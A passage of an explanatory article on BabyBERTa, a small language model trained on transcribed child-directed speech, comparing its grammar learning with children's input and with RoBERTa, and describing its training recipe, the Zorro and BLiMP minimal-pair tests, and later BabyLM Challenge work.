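# Language models trained on child-directed speech: BabyBERTa and the gap to a six-year-old's syntax

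## What is being compared: a child's input and a small model's grammar

Children acquire most of the grammar of their first language by about the age of six, mainly by listening to people talk. Some of that talk is child-directed speech, which is what adults say to young children. It has short sentences, stock phrases, a lot of repetition and a small vocabulary. Researchers have transcribed such conversations for decades and pooled the transcripts in a shared archive called CHILDES. Some researchers now use the transcripts to train language models, the family of programs behind today's chatbots, to see how much grammar a learner can get from the words alone, without the voice, the room or whatever the adult was pointing at. BabyBERTa, which appeared in 2021, is one such model.

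### Language models and minimal pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. During training, it predicts words in a large body of text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the words that occurred more probable. Nobody labels the nouns or marks sentences as wrong, so any grammar the model learns comes from the text and the model's design.

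A causal language model, such as GPT, predicts each word from the words before it. A masked language model fills in hidden words in a sentence using the words on both sides, so in "can the ___ change?" it can use "change" as well as "can the". BERT (2018), its successor RoBERTa (2019) and BabyBERTa are all masked models. The choice between causal and masked models matters somewhat for research on children. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object that masked models, unlike people, cannot produce sentences, although they also find that masked models do better than causal ones on the usual grammar tests.

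Those tests mostly use minimal pairs: two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. For a causal model the score is the probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A masked model yields no such left-to-right product, so researchers have to settle on a substitute.

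For their own test in *BabyBERTa*, Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) wrote the pair "can the husband change?" and "can the husband changes?". The second is wrong because English requires the bare form of the verb after "can", even when the subject stands in between. Yet every run of two or three words in it is fine by itself. "Can the husband" could open many questions, and "the husband changes" is good English. The mistake shows up only when one connects "changes" with "can". A model that has learned only that singular nouns tend to precede verbs in -s will prefer the wrong sentence, and they included the pair to catch such models.

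Random guessing gets half of all pairs right. Because the two sentences in a pair differ by only a word or so, the effects of sentence length and word rarity largely cancel out, which is much of the method's appeal. But if "change" is more common than "changes" in the training text, a model could pass this pair without any grasp of "can".

### How many words a child hears

RoBERTa-base, the standard-size version of RoBERTa, learned from about 30 billion words of web text. Huebner and colleagues estimate that middle-class English-speaking children hear no more than 10 to 50 million words by about age six, when their grammar is nearly adult-like. The model therefore learned from at least 600 times as many words.

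The figure of 10 to 50 million words goes back to Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded talk in American homes and published *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* in 1995. According to Brookes Publishing's page for the book, their best-known result is that over four years a child in a professional family would hear almost 45 million words, and a child in a family on welfare 13 million. These totals are based on little data. According to *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, Hart and Risley recorded a convenience sample of 42 families in Kansas, only six of them on welfare, for one hour a month while the children were between 10 and 36 months old, then extrapolated linearly.

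Later authors have interpreted the same data differently. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) derive a range of 3 to 11 million words a year from it, and also cite a newer estimate of 2 to 7 million by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017). *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year, which is the top of the first range. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) gives rough bounds of about a million words a month at the upper end and a tenth of that for children who grow up with little talk around them.

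| Estimate | As published | Carried to the sixth birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Risley, as used by Huebner and colleagues | 10–50 million by about six | 10–50 million |
| Hart and Risley, as used by Warstadt and Bowman | 3–11 million a year | 18–66 million |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, as used by Warstadt and Bowman | 2–7 million a year | 12–42 million |
| Frank (2023) | 0.1–1 million a month | 7–72 million |

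The last column is a simple multiplication that assumes a constant rate from birth. By this calculation, Huebner and colleagues' range of 10 to 50 million words is somewhat low for Hart and Risley's data. This hardly matters for the comparison with RoBERTa-base, where even 72 million words would leave a gap of more than 400 to one. It matters more for BabyBERTa, whose training text of about 5 million words falls below every lower bound in the table. Huebner and colleagues partly make up the difference by presenting each sentence ten times with different words hidden, which they count as 50 million words of experience. Bazin and colleagues consider such repetition an overlooked advantage for the model, since a child hears each sentence once.

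The amount of speech children hear varies widely. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports automatic counts from the homes of 84 two-year-olds, where adults spoke between 4,228 and 34,418 words a day, with a mean of 17,267. At a steady rate, that would be 1.5 to 12.6 million words a year. Warstadt and Bowman note that Hart and Risley's yearly figures cover all speech in the home, including talk between adults. In some communities, adults rarely address small children at all. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a contest to train models on at most 100 million words, also treats child-directed speech as only part of what children hear. A corpus made up entirely of child-directed speech is therefore an idealisation, whatever its size.

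RoBERTa was trained on little data by current standards. According to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens (words, word parts and punctuation marks), while an American child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives ranges of 10⁷ to 10⁸ words for early development and often 10¹² to 10¹³ for large models. The content of the training data is also a problem. Wilcox and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that text scraped from the internet includes linguistics textbooks, with the key example sentences that a test of grammar would use.

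Why children need so much less is an open question. Frank suggests three compatible explanations: evolution has equipped infants with knowledge or constraints, children can see and touch what people talk about, and much of their input comes from conversations in which they take part. Some of the gap may also come from testing children on simple, well-supported tasks and models on hard ones. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) complicates any attempt to express the gap as a single ratio. Frank fitted growth curves to parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children. An exponent of 1 in these curves means that a word heard at age three counts for as much as a word heard at age one. The children's average exponents were between 10.6 and 13.3, while those of models trained on 24 million words from CHILDES clustered around 1. These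 results concern vocabulary, and syntax may behave differently.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Interest in child-sized input comes from an old dispute. In 1965, Noam Chomsky made what is now called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus: what children hear is too limited to determine the grammar they acquire, so some of that grammar must be innate.

Yes/no questions are the usual illustration. In English, "the dog is hungry" becomes "is the dog hungry?". A child could infer a linear rule, based on word order, that moves the first "is" to the front, or a hierarchical rule, based on clauses and phrases, that moves the "is" of the main clause. The rules give the same result for short sentences but differ on "the dog that is barking is hungry", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "is the dog that barking is hungry?". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus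 Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which sentences that would distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of child-directed speech. Children nevertheless learn the hierarchical rule.

Yang and colleagues set out the general argument that learners must have biases specific to language. Learners reliably find the right generalisation among many candidates, even though their input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and fails to eliminate most of the wrong ones. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could do that. The similarity of children's grammars adds to the puzzle. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, describe six children whose speech other researchers recorded from age one to three. On average, any two of them shared fewer than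 20% of their first 100 words, yet their grammars were highly alike.

Opponents attack the second and fourth steps. The input may be richer than it looks, because a child can learn about a rare construction indirectly, from more common ones that obey the same principle. And "hard to see how" is a weak premise once somebody builds a general-purpose learner that succeeds. Large language models look like such learners, and they count against the strong claim that no amount of text would be enough. But as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes, they don't refute the claim about children, because they receive orders of magnitude more words than a child does. This is the appeal of training a model on only as much language as a child receives.

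### What success or failure would show

Warstadt and Bowman hold that with such models "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results". To test whether acquiring a certain piece of grammar requires a particular advantage, such as an inborn preference for hierarchical rules, researchers can train a model without that advantage and test it on the grammar. If the model succeeds, and has no other edge over a child, the advantage was unnecessary. A failure is harder to interpret because the model also had no access to sight, tone of voice or conversation, and a child who had all of these might have managed without the disputed preference.

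In principle, a model that failed despite having all of a child's advantages and more would also be strong evidence for innate grammar. Nobody knows how to build such a model, whereas it is easy to train one on less text. Even a model's success wouldn't rule out innate grammar, because children may be born with knowledge they could have learned. Models trained on little text also keep some advantages over children, such as punctuation and spaces between words. Wilcox and colleagues judge that having text already divided into words helps too little to spoil the comparison, at least for syntax and meaning.

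How much a single result shows depends on which positions were considered possible beforehand. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) distinguishes four, ranging from the view that any learner trained on CHILDES will generalise as people do to the view that only learners with a built-in hierarchical bias will. A single network that fails to generalise as people do refutes the first position but provides little evidence about the other three, and a single success by a network without the bias would refute the last.

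*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the 2023 reply to Steven Piantadosi, defends the reverse ranking. It argues that a failure proves that this model, in this setting, is the wrong model of human cognition, while a success counts only if there are outside reasons to find the model plausible. That seems right about models of the mind, but Warstadt and Bowman are asking what can be learned from a given input, which can be tested with a learner quite unlike a human. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to set aside. They argue that an existence proof requires trust in the test, because if a model can pass by a shortcut unrelated to sentence structure, its success is inconclusive at best. Bazin and colleagues conclude that, on the evidence so far, results from models trained on 100 million words or fewer neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument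 nor show that innate grammar is necessary.

### BabyBERTa

Philip Huebner and Cynthia Fisher of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign built BabyBERTa with Elior Sulem and Dan Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, as a scaled-down RoBERTa for developmental psychologists to use. They asked which settings and training methods suit a model with so little data, how quickly and how far such a model can acquire basic English grammar from as much input as a six-year-old has had, and whether child-directed language plays a special role compared with ordinary written text such as Wikipedia. Their main claim is that after training on 5 million words of transcribed speech to children aged one to six, BabyBERTa has grammatical knowledge comparable to that of RoBERTa-base, with about 15 times fewer parameters and 6,000 times fewer words. The claim is based on Zorro, a set of minimal pairs they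 wrote themselves, on which the two models scored within half a point of each other. They also reported chance-level results in several areas of grammar, and said that more phenomena and more languages should be tested before anyone draws strong conclusions about learnability.

The headline result compares BabyBERTa with another model, RoBERTa. Huebner and colleagues collected no human judgements on their test, from children or adults, so a score close to RoBERTa's does not by itself show what stage of a child's syntactic development BabyBERTa matches. It also leaves open whether such a model knows the syntax that a six-year-old knows.

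## Preparing the transcripts and training the model

BabyBERTa learned from AO-CHILDES (age-ordered CHILDES), a corpus of about five million words that American adults addressed to children aged one to six. Huebner and Willits (2018) used an earlier version for research on word meaning in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*. They collected every CHILDES transcript of a typically developing child up to age three from an American English-speaking household, 2,873 transcripts from 52 studies in all. Some researchers had recorded families at home, others in a laboratory, where parent and child read a book, had a meal or played with toys. Huebner and Willits call the collection a useful approximation, because the sessions cover only a narrow range of what parents and children do together.

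### What the transcripts contain

The corpus behind BabyBERTa has 723,524 sentences with an average length of 6.4 words. By a count of question marks, 42% of them are questions. That count is rough, since transcribers also used question marks for rising intonation. Huebner and colleagues print samples for readers who are used to edited text, including these:

| What it illustrates | Example |
|---|---|
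| False start | here let's find ah the gorilla . |
| Dialect or error | is that what you talking about . |
| Contraction | you wanna go play ? |
| Song | with an oink and a moo and a quack quack . |
| Invented word | want to floppity ? |
| Imitated sound | vroom vroom vroom vroom . |
| Question mark for intonation | that is a real nice building ? |

Huebner and colleagues converted all the text to lower case, so the model can't use capital letters to recognise names. The text also lacks the brackets, colons and dashes that help to mark off phrases in writing. It does have a punctuation mark at the end of every sentence, whereas a child has only pauses and intonation to tell where a sentence ends.

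They also removed all sentences of fewer than three words, such as "no!", which makes the average sentence in the corpus longer than in real speech to children. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) describes a corpus later rebuilt from the same North American recordings because the original had gaps in its age information. The new corpus includes only what mothers and fathers said, and has 3.82 million words in 862,992 utterances, or 4.4 words per utterance.

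The age range of one to six is also a little misleading. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) reports that about 90% of the English data in CHILDES comes from conversations with children between two and five, and that the archive as a whole skews younger. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) therefore compares AO-CHILDES with the experience of a three-year-old. If a child hears a million words a month, a generous estimate, the corpus amounts to about 14% of what a three-year-old has heard. If the child hears a tenth of that, the corpus amounts to more than three years' worth of speech.

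### From words to tokens

The model works with tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Huebner and colleagues produced the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a corpus into a new symbol, until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones are split into several.

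BabyBERTa's vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, compared with 50,265 for RoBERTa. The size is based on estimates that an average English-speaking six-year-old knows 5,000 to 6,000 root words, with some room for word parts. The correspondence is loose, because "walk", "walks" and "walked" count as one root word but can be three tokens. Still, an average sentence in AO-CHILDES has 6.4 words and 7.3 tokens, so most words are single tokens.

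Huebner and colleagues derived the list from the child-directed speech in AO-CHILDES and from two written corpora that they used for comparison, one of news articles simplified for schoolchildren and one of Wikipedia articles. BabyBERTa therefore starts with a little information that a preschooler lacks about which strings of letters are frequent in writing, though this probably matters little for grammar.

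Whether a small vocabulary helps depends on the test. Huebner and colleagues list it among the settings that considerably improved accuracy on Zorro. On BLiMP, which has rarer words, a version of BabyBERTa with a 50,000-token vocabulary scored 63.2%, slightly higher than the standard version's 61.6%.

### The network and the training run

BabyBERTa is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each token as a list of 256 numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through eight layers. Each layer has eight attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens in the sentence and adds up information from them in those proportions. This lets the vector for "change" in "can the husband change?" reflect the presence of "can" three words earlier. A small network then expands each vector to 1,024 numbers and compresses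 it back to 256. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at any position into a probability for each of the 8,192 tokens. RoBERTa-base works the same way but has twelve layers, twelve heads and vectors of 768 numbers.

Huebner and colleagues give BabyBERTa's parameter count as 5 million in one place and 8 million in another. The second figure is correct. The trained parameter file in Hugging Face's *BabyBERTa-1* repository is 34.1 megabytes, which makes 8.5 million parameters at the usual four bytes each. The architecture gives the same total, with about 6.3 million parameters in the eight layers, 2.1 million in the table of token vectors, and a small remainder. This total also fits the statement that BabyBERTa is about 15 times smaller than RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters.

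At each training step, the model receives a batch of 16 sentences and predicts certain tokens in them. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error on those predictions. A run takes two hours on a single GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card, whereas training RoBERTa-base took a day on 1,024 data-centre cards.

Each BabyBERTa input is exactly one sentence, whereas RoBERTa's inputs span several. Putting more than one sentence into an input lowered BabyBERTa's Zorro score by one or two points. According to the project's GitHub page, this holds for CHILDES but not for other corpora.

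Huebner and colleagues estimate that BabyBERTa gets 50 million words of experience, but this is a maximum because it assumes that the model is trained on all ten copies of each sentence. They stopped the models in their comparison of corpora after 260,000 steps, the most that the smallest corpus allowed, and give the same limit in their summary of BabyBERTa. At 16 sentences per step, that is 4.2 million presentations, or about 27 million words, with each sentence presented fewer than six times on average. The models they later released ran for 400,000 steps, which is about nine presentations per sentence and 41 million words.

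They tuned the settings by hand, one at a time. For each setting, they tried at least two values above the default and two below, and trained at least three models per value. They are less clear about how they measured success. In the main text, they describe tuning on the prediction of hidden words in a part of AO-CHILDES they set aside. Elsewhere they mention using holistic scoring, a way of scoring the grammar test, to tune BabyBERTa, and their appendix sorts the settings by their effect on accuracy. If the grammar test guided their choices, BabyBERTa had an advantage on it over the RoBERTa-base model they trained on the same transcripts, for which they changed only the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment).

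### Hiding words, and why visible ones teach copying

The most consequential setting concerns how the training procedure hides words. Take a stretch of 100 tokens. In the standard practice, which RoBERTa inherited from BERT, the procedure picks 15 of them at random as targets. On average, it replaces 12 of these with a mask symbol, swaps 1.5 for random tokens and leaves 1.5 as they were. The model must predict the original token at all 15 positions, and the training procedure minimises

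loss = − Σ log P(wᵢ | s′), summed over the target positions i,

where wᵢ is the original token at position i and s′ is the sentence after the changes. The other 85 tokens serve only as context. Leaving some targets visible is called unmasking.

BabyBERTa learns by predicting 15% of the tokens in its training text. Training masks 90% of these target tokens and replaces the other 10% with random tokens, leaving none visible. Since an average sentence in AO-CHILDES has only 7.3 tokens, the model predicts about one token each time it sees a sentence.

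In the sentence "where does the bird go?", the target word might be "does". If the procedure hides it, the model receives "where ___ the bird go?" and can find the answer only from the other words. The bare form "go" rules out "is", and the singular "bird" favours "does" over "do". If the procedure swaps "does" for another word, as in "where spoon the bird go?", the model again has to rely on the other words. If "does" stays visible, the model can get the answer right by copying it from the input. Huebner and colleagues call this wasted computation, since a model can learn how words depend on each other only by attending to more than one at a time.

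Targets left unchanged make up only 1.5 tokens in 100, but they can do much damage, probably because they teach the model to copy visible words. Nothing in the input marks a visible word as a target, so the model can't treat such targets as a special case. Under standard practice, a visible target is the correct answer half the time and a random token the other half. Random tokens seldom fit their surroundings, so when the visible word looks at all plausible, copying it is nearly always right. In BabyBERTa's training, every visible target is a random substitute, so copying it is wrong except by rare coincidence, and the model has to predict from context even where it can see a word.

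This difference affects holistic scoring, the method behind BabyBERTa's main result. The method gives the model each whole sentence with nothing hidden and adds up the prediction errors at every position. The sentence with the lower total counts as the model's choice. A model that has learned to copy its input makes only small errors on either sentence of a minimal pair, so its choice between them is weak evidence of what it knows about grammar.

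BERT's developers used unmasking to prepare the model for fine-tuning, the further training on a specific task that users typically do after the initial training. The inputs for these tasks contain no mask symbols, and unmasking gets the model used to their absence. BabyBERTa is trained without unmasking, and Huebner and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore do worse after fine-tuning. They left measuring the size of this effect to later work.

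### The scores

The table lists overall accuracy on Zorro under holistic scoring, where guessing would give 50%. For the models that Huebner and colleagues trained themselves, the main score comes from the best of three runs. The averages cover ten runs for BabyBERTa and three for the versions of RoBERTa-base trained on less data.

| Model | Training text | Visible targets | Headline score | Average |
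|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion words of web text | yes | 81.0 | 82.5 (one model) |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 million words of Wikipedia and books | yes | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | AO-CHILDES | yes | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES | yes | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES | no | 80.5 | 77.9 |

Removing the visible targets raised BabyBERTa's headline score by 24 points, which explains the near tie with RoBERTa-base. The average scores are a better guide to what the recipe usually produces. By that measure, the gain was 17 points, and BabyBERTa scored three to five points below RoBERTa-base, depending on which of the larger model's two scores is used.

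For RoBERTa-base trained on AO-CHILDES, the best score from three runs is lower than the average of three runs, so Huebner and colleagues must have used different runs or slightly different versions of the test for the two columns.

BabyBERTa's scores also vary a good deal between training runs. On the page for the released models, Huebner and colleagues report that three models, picked at random from ten, scored 80.3, 78.6 and 74.5 on a revised version of Zorro. A researcher who trains one copy could easily get a score four points below the published figure.

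The smaller network did not help by itself. When trained on AO-CHILDES with visible targets, BabyBERTa and RoBERTa-base both average about 60%. Huebner and colleagues still rank model size as the second most important factor, after unmasking and ahead of single-sentence inputs, so size presumably mattered only once the visible targets were removed. They did not report results for a full-size RoBERTa trained on AO-CHILDES without visible targets, which would have settled the question.

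The developers also used different software for the two models, training RoBERTa-base on AO-CHILDES with the fairseq package and BabyBERTa with the transformers package. They report on GitHub that they failed to reproduce BabyBERTa's results in fairseq, and they suspect differences in the initial parameter values, numerical precision or text preparation. Some of the difference in performance between the two models may therefore have nothing to do with their design. The comparison of BabyBERTa with and without visible targets should avoid this problem, but its result depends heavily on holistic scoring, and the gain nearly disappears when sentences are scored by hiding each word in turn.

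Huebner and colleagues also tried to introduce visible targets gradually, hoping to combine the benefit for grammar with some preparation for fine-tuning. They took the idea from findings that adults pronounce words less intelligibly to children than to other adults, and that infants at first recognise words imperfectly. The share of targets left visible rose steadily from zero to the usual 10% over training. To slow the change, they trained on AO-CHILDES and the two written corpora together, about three times as much text. Early in training, the model did much better than one with standard unmasking, but it had lost the entire advantage by the end.

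Visible targets therefore harm the model late in training as well as early. If they mainly prevented a model from learning grammar, a model that had spent much of its training with few or none of them should have kept part of its lead. The result fits better with the idea that visible targets change how the model processes unmasked words.

### What later users of the recipe found

Two entries to the first BabyLM Challenge reused BabyBERTa's recipe in 2023. Both trained on about 10 million words that included transcribed speech, children's books and Wikipedia. They tested mainly on BLiMP, so their scores are not comparable with those on Zorro.

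In *ToddlerBERTa*, Çağatan (2023) trained about 180 models in five sizes, from 0.75 million to 92 million parameters. Within each size, Çağatan varied the number of mask patterns per sentence (1 to 50), the number of passes through the resulting data (1, 5 or 10) and the batch size (16 to 128).

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa's original settings | 8.5 million | 66.6 |
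| Same size, more mask patterns and passes | 8.5 million | 74.1 |
| Best model overall | 92 million | 76.7 |

More training on the same text thus raised the score by 7.5 points, and using a network eleven times larger added only another 2.6. Huebner and colleagues had chosen a small network to avoid overfitting, where a network memorises its few training sentences instead of learning general patterns. The success of the 92-million-parameter model suggests that a large network can learn well from little text if the training suits it, although Çağatan's corpus was twice as large as AO-CHILDES and more varied. Çağatan also used BLiMP to choose the best settings, so the top scores are somewhat inflated.

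The winning model was trained on each sentence 100 times, in five passes through the data with 20 mask patterns per sentence. This amounts to about a billion words in all. By the highest estimate, a child has heard 72 million words by their sixth birthday.

In the other entry, *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition*, Opper, Morrison and Siddharth (2023) tested whether a BabyBERTa-like model learns more grammar from a curriculum, meaning training material arranged from simple to complex. They doubled the width of the network, which barely affected grammar, and enlarged the vocabulary to 30,000 tokens to suit the more varied text. One curriculum began with short, predictable sequences, another with sequences of frequent words, and a third with short blocks of text that grew longer during training. None of them beat random sampling.

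Opper and colleagues attribute the result to random sampling. Transcribed speech made up 56% of the tokens but 80% of the lines, because utterances are short. Sampling lines at random therefore devotes most training steps to speech, and nearly 60% to AO-CHILDES and film subtitles alone. When they cut the text into blocks of 32 tokens instead, the proportion of steps on speech fell to match its share of the tokens, and the BLiMP score dropped from 73.1 to 66.0. They conclude that the share of training steps on simple speech matters more than its share of the words.

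Blocks also cut sentences in half, which could be another cause of the drop. But in a separate comparison of equal length, a model trained only on the speech did consistently better than one trained only on the written text. This supports their explanation, though it doesn't show how much of the seven-point drop each cause accounts for. Either way, the result favours BabyBERTa's practice of feeding the model one whole sentence at a time.

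Opper and colleagues also ordered the source corpora from simple to complex, starting with AO-CHILDES and ending with Wikipedia. This order scored 74.1 on BLiMP, compared with 73.1 for random sampling and 71.9 for the reverse order. On a second mixture, in which AO-CHILDES was the only speech and supplied just 4% of the tokens, the simple-to-complex order scored 72.2 and random sampling 70.8. Opper and colleagues describe both advantages over random sampling as slight, and think ordering may be more useful where simple speech is scarce.

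The order within AO-CHILDES seems to matter even less. The corpus is ordered by the children's age, but the main BabyBERTa models were trained on sentences drawn at random. Huebner and colleagues found that training in sequence gave worse results overall, which they attribute to copies of a sentence ending up in the same batch. Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2, a causal model, on CHILDES in different orders. It scored 75.6% on Zorro when the transcripts ran from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6% in the reverse order and 76.9% in random order.

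### Repeated passes over the data

A child hears each sentence once, but BabyBERTa's training repeats each sentence, and Çağatan's does so many more times. The first two BabyLM Challenges set no limit on passes through the training data because, the organisers argued, people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this assumption, which is a substantial one about how children acquire syntax. The third and fourth Challenges limited training to ten passes.

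Counting passes somewhat overstates a masked model's advantage over a child, because the model predicts only 15% of the tokens on each pass, whereas a causal model predicts all of them. After ten passes, a masked model has predicted each token 1.5 times on average, and it has never predicted about a fifth of them. But it has still used each sentence as context ten times, which a child has not.

Training without such repetition is hard. Feng and colleagues tried a compromise between ordinary training and a child's single pass. They divided the data into sections by age and trained on each section several times before moving on to the next, without going back. This was workable for GPT-2, but RoBERTa ended up barely above chance, and they did not interpret its results. Masked models of this kind seem to need to return to old material throughout training. That makes them poor models of how a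 child encounters speech, though they may still show what information the transcripts contain.

Repetition may also do harm. Çağatan's best model did poorly on a test of whether a model generalises by linguistic features or by superficial ones, such as which word comes first, scoring 2.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. Çağatan suspects that repeating the same sentences too often was partly to blame. This is unconfirmed, because the other models in that comparison, which the organisers trained with a different recipe, did little better.

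### What belongs in a child's input

The conversations in CHILDES include what the children said. Researchers disagree about whether a model should learn from the children's speech, and even about whether BabyBERTa did. Feng and colleagues write that Huebner and colleagues kept the children's utterances and removed the speaker labels. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* instead describes AO-CHILDES as filtered to the child-directed portion. The second account is more likely to be correct, because Huebner and colleagues state that the speakers in AO-CHILDES are caregivers.

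Feng and colleagues argue for keeping the children's utterances, because without them a transcript becomes a series of answers to missing questions, whereas a real child hears the whole exchange. They found that a model does better if the transcript also labels the speakers, since children's utterances differ systematically from adults'. The argument has little force for BabyBERTa, which receives single sentences without the previous turn. Including the children's sentences would mostly have added toddlers' errors to the examples it learned grammar from.

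Whether to include the children's own utterances greatly affects corpus size. The organisers of the first BabyLM Challenge counted fewer than 10 million words of available transcribed child-directed speech. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) reports using all the English material in CHILDES, including the children's utterances, for a total of 29 million words. Bazin and colleagues warn that researchers often treat CHILDES as a corpus of child-directed speech even though much of it is speech by children.

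Researchers haven't agreed on the share of books either. Parents read to children from an early age, and sentences in picture books can be richer in vocabulary and syntax than those in conversation. AO-CHILDES includes some book language because several recorded sessions involved reading aloud, but it has no separate portion of books. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* justifies a corpus with 56% speech by noting that most of a hearing child's input is spoken, though less so as the child learns to read. The corpus for the challenge's second edition had 58% speech and about 26 million words of children's stories. Entrants could also bring their own data, and Bazin and colleagues estimate that the winner's training text was only about 19% transcribed speech and 10% child-directed speech. Yang and colleagues used 75% speech in their work on the poverty of the stimulus.

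Bazin and colleagues add that every word counts equally in such percentages. A child may learn less from a word on television than from the same word spoken by a parent who is pointing at something.

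## Building a grammar test from words a child knows

Huebner and colleagues based Zorro on BLiMP, the standard English benchmark of minimal pairs. BLiMP's sentences contain many words that don't appear in the training data of a model trained on speech to children.

### BLiMP and its vocabulary

For the *BLiMP* benchmark, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) searched several syntax textbooks for the parts of English grammar that linguists treat as basic. They kept those they could illustrate with two sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item. The benchmark covers 12 phenomena, or areas of grammar, divided into 67 paradigms of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Where they could, they tested a rule in two ways. For example, one paradigm changes the noun, contrasting "that chair" with "that chairs", and another changes the determiner, contrasting "that chair" with "those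 chair".

Each paradigm has a template that fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences of a pair. A script generates the sentences by filling the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Every item has labels for its grammatical and semantic properties, so the script can give a verb the kinds of subject and object it normally takes.

BLiMP uses an adult's vocabulary. One of its pairs is "these casseroles disgust Kayla" and "these casseroles disgusts Kayla". To choose correctly, a model must have learned that "casseroles" is plural and "disgust" is a verb, as well as the agreement rule. Huebner and colleagues report that many of BLiMP's names and verbs never occur in their training texts. BabyBERTa still produces a score for such words, but a wrong choice may only mean that it hasn't learned them.

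Models trained on adult text can have the same problem. Warstadt and colleagues tested a network trained on whole words from Wikipedia, and it scored 5.2 points lower on agreement with irregular nouns than with regular ones. They attribute the gap to irregular nouns missing from its vocabulary, such as "theses" and "alumni", rather than to irregular plurals as such.

Huebner and colleagues ran several models on both tests, and the results give a rough idea of how much BLiMP underrates BabyBERTa. The scores below all come from hiding one token at a time.

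| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Zorro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion words of web text | 85.4 | 90.2 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 million words of Wikipedia and books | 74.1 | 78.1 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | AO-CHILDES | 62.1 | 72.4 | 10.3 |
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES | 61.6 | 78.0 | 16.4 |

The models trained on adult text score four or five points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP, so Zorro is probably somewhat easier for any model. The models trained on child-directed speech gain two to four times as much, so BLiMP seems to put them at a disadvantage, although its longer sentences may explain some of that.

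### Choosing and balancing the words

Huebner and colleagues started with BabyBERTa's vocabulary. According to the project's repository, *Zorro*, a script discarded word fragments, strings not in an English dictionary, and stop-words (mostly function words such as "the"). Another script sorted the remaining words by part of speech, and a person marked each one as usable or not.

They also excluded words without one dominant meaning, because word counts combine all of a word's meanings. A word like "seal" could refer to an animal in speech to children and to a stamp on a document in Wikipedia, so a model trained on one corpus would learn the wrong sense. The finished test uses 571 content words.

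Huebner and colleagues then balanced the word lists so that they could compare models trained on different texts. If the nouns in the test were more common in AO-CHILDES than in Wikipedia, a model trained on AO-CHILDES could score higher just because it had seen them more often. They adjusted each list of nouns, verbs or adjectives until the total occurrences of its words differed by at most 1,000 between AO-CHILDES, the simplified news articles and a Wikipedia sample. For all the content words together, the totals are 3.48, 3.41 and 3.34 million, a spread of about 4%.

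Individual words can still differ greatly in frequency between corpora. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) report that "daddy" occurs 7,028 times in their child-directed corpus and 5 times in a Wikipedia sample of the same size, while "president" occurs 49 times in the child-directed corpus and 1,473 times in the Wikipedia sample. A list that mixed such words could have equal total counts in both corpora even though only half the words were common in each model's training data.

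Models also had unequal exposure to the test words during training, even though the words' counts in the corpora were equal. Training stopped after the same number of sentences for every corpus. AO-CHILDES has the most sentences, so each one came up fewer than six times on average, compared with 7.9 times for the Wikipedia sample. A model trained on Wikipedia was therefore exposed to the test words about a third more often, which puts child-directed speech at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

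### Templates and phenomena

Huebner and colleagues wrote several short templates for each paradigm. The templates are simpler than BLiMP's because the researchers were interested in the grammar that school-age children should know. For example, the template "the [noun] by the [noun] is [adjective]" yields "the brother by the lion is red". The ungrammatical version makes the first noun plural, as in "the brothers by the lion is red". A script fills the slots at random from the balanced lists until each paradigm has 2,000 pairs, for a total of 46,000 pairs across 23 paradigms.

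The table gives one published example for each phenomenon. An ellipsis stands for opening words that the two sentences share.

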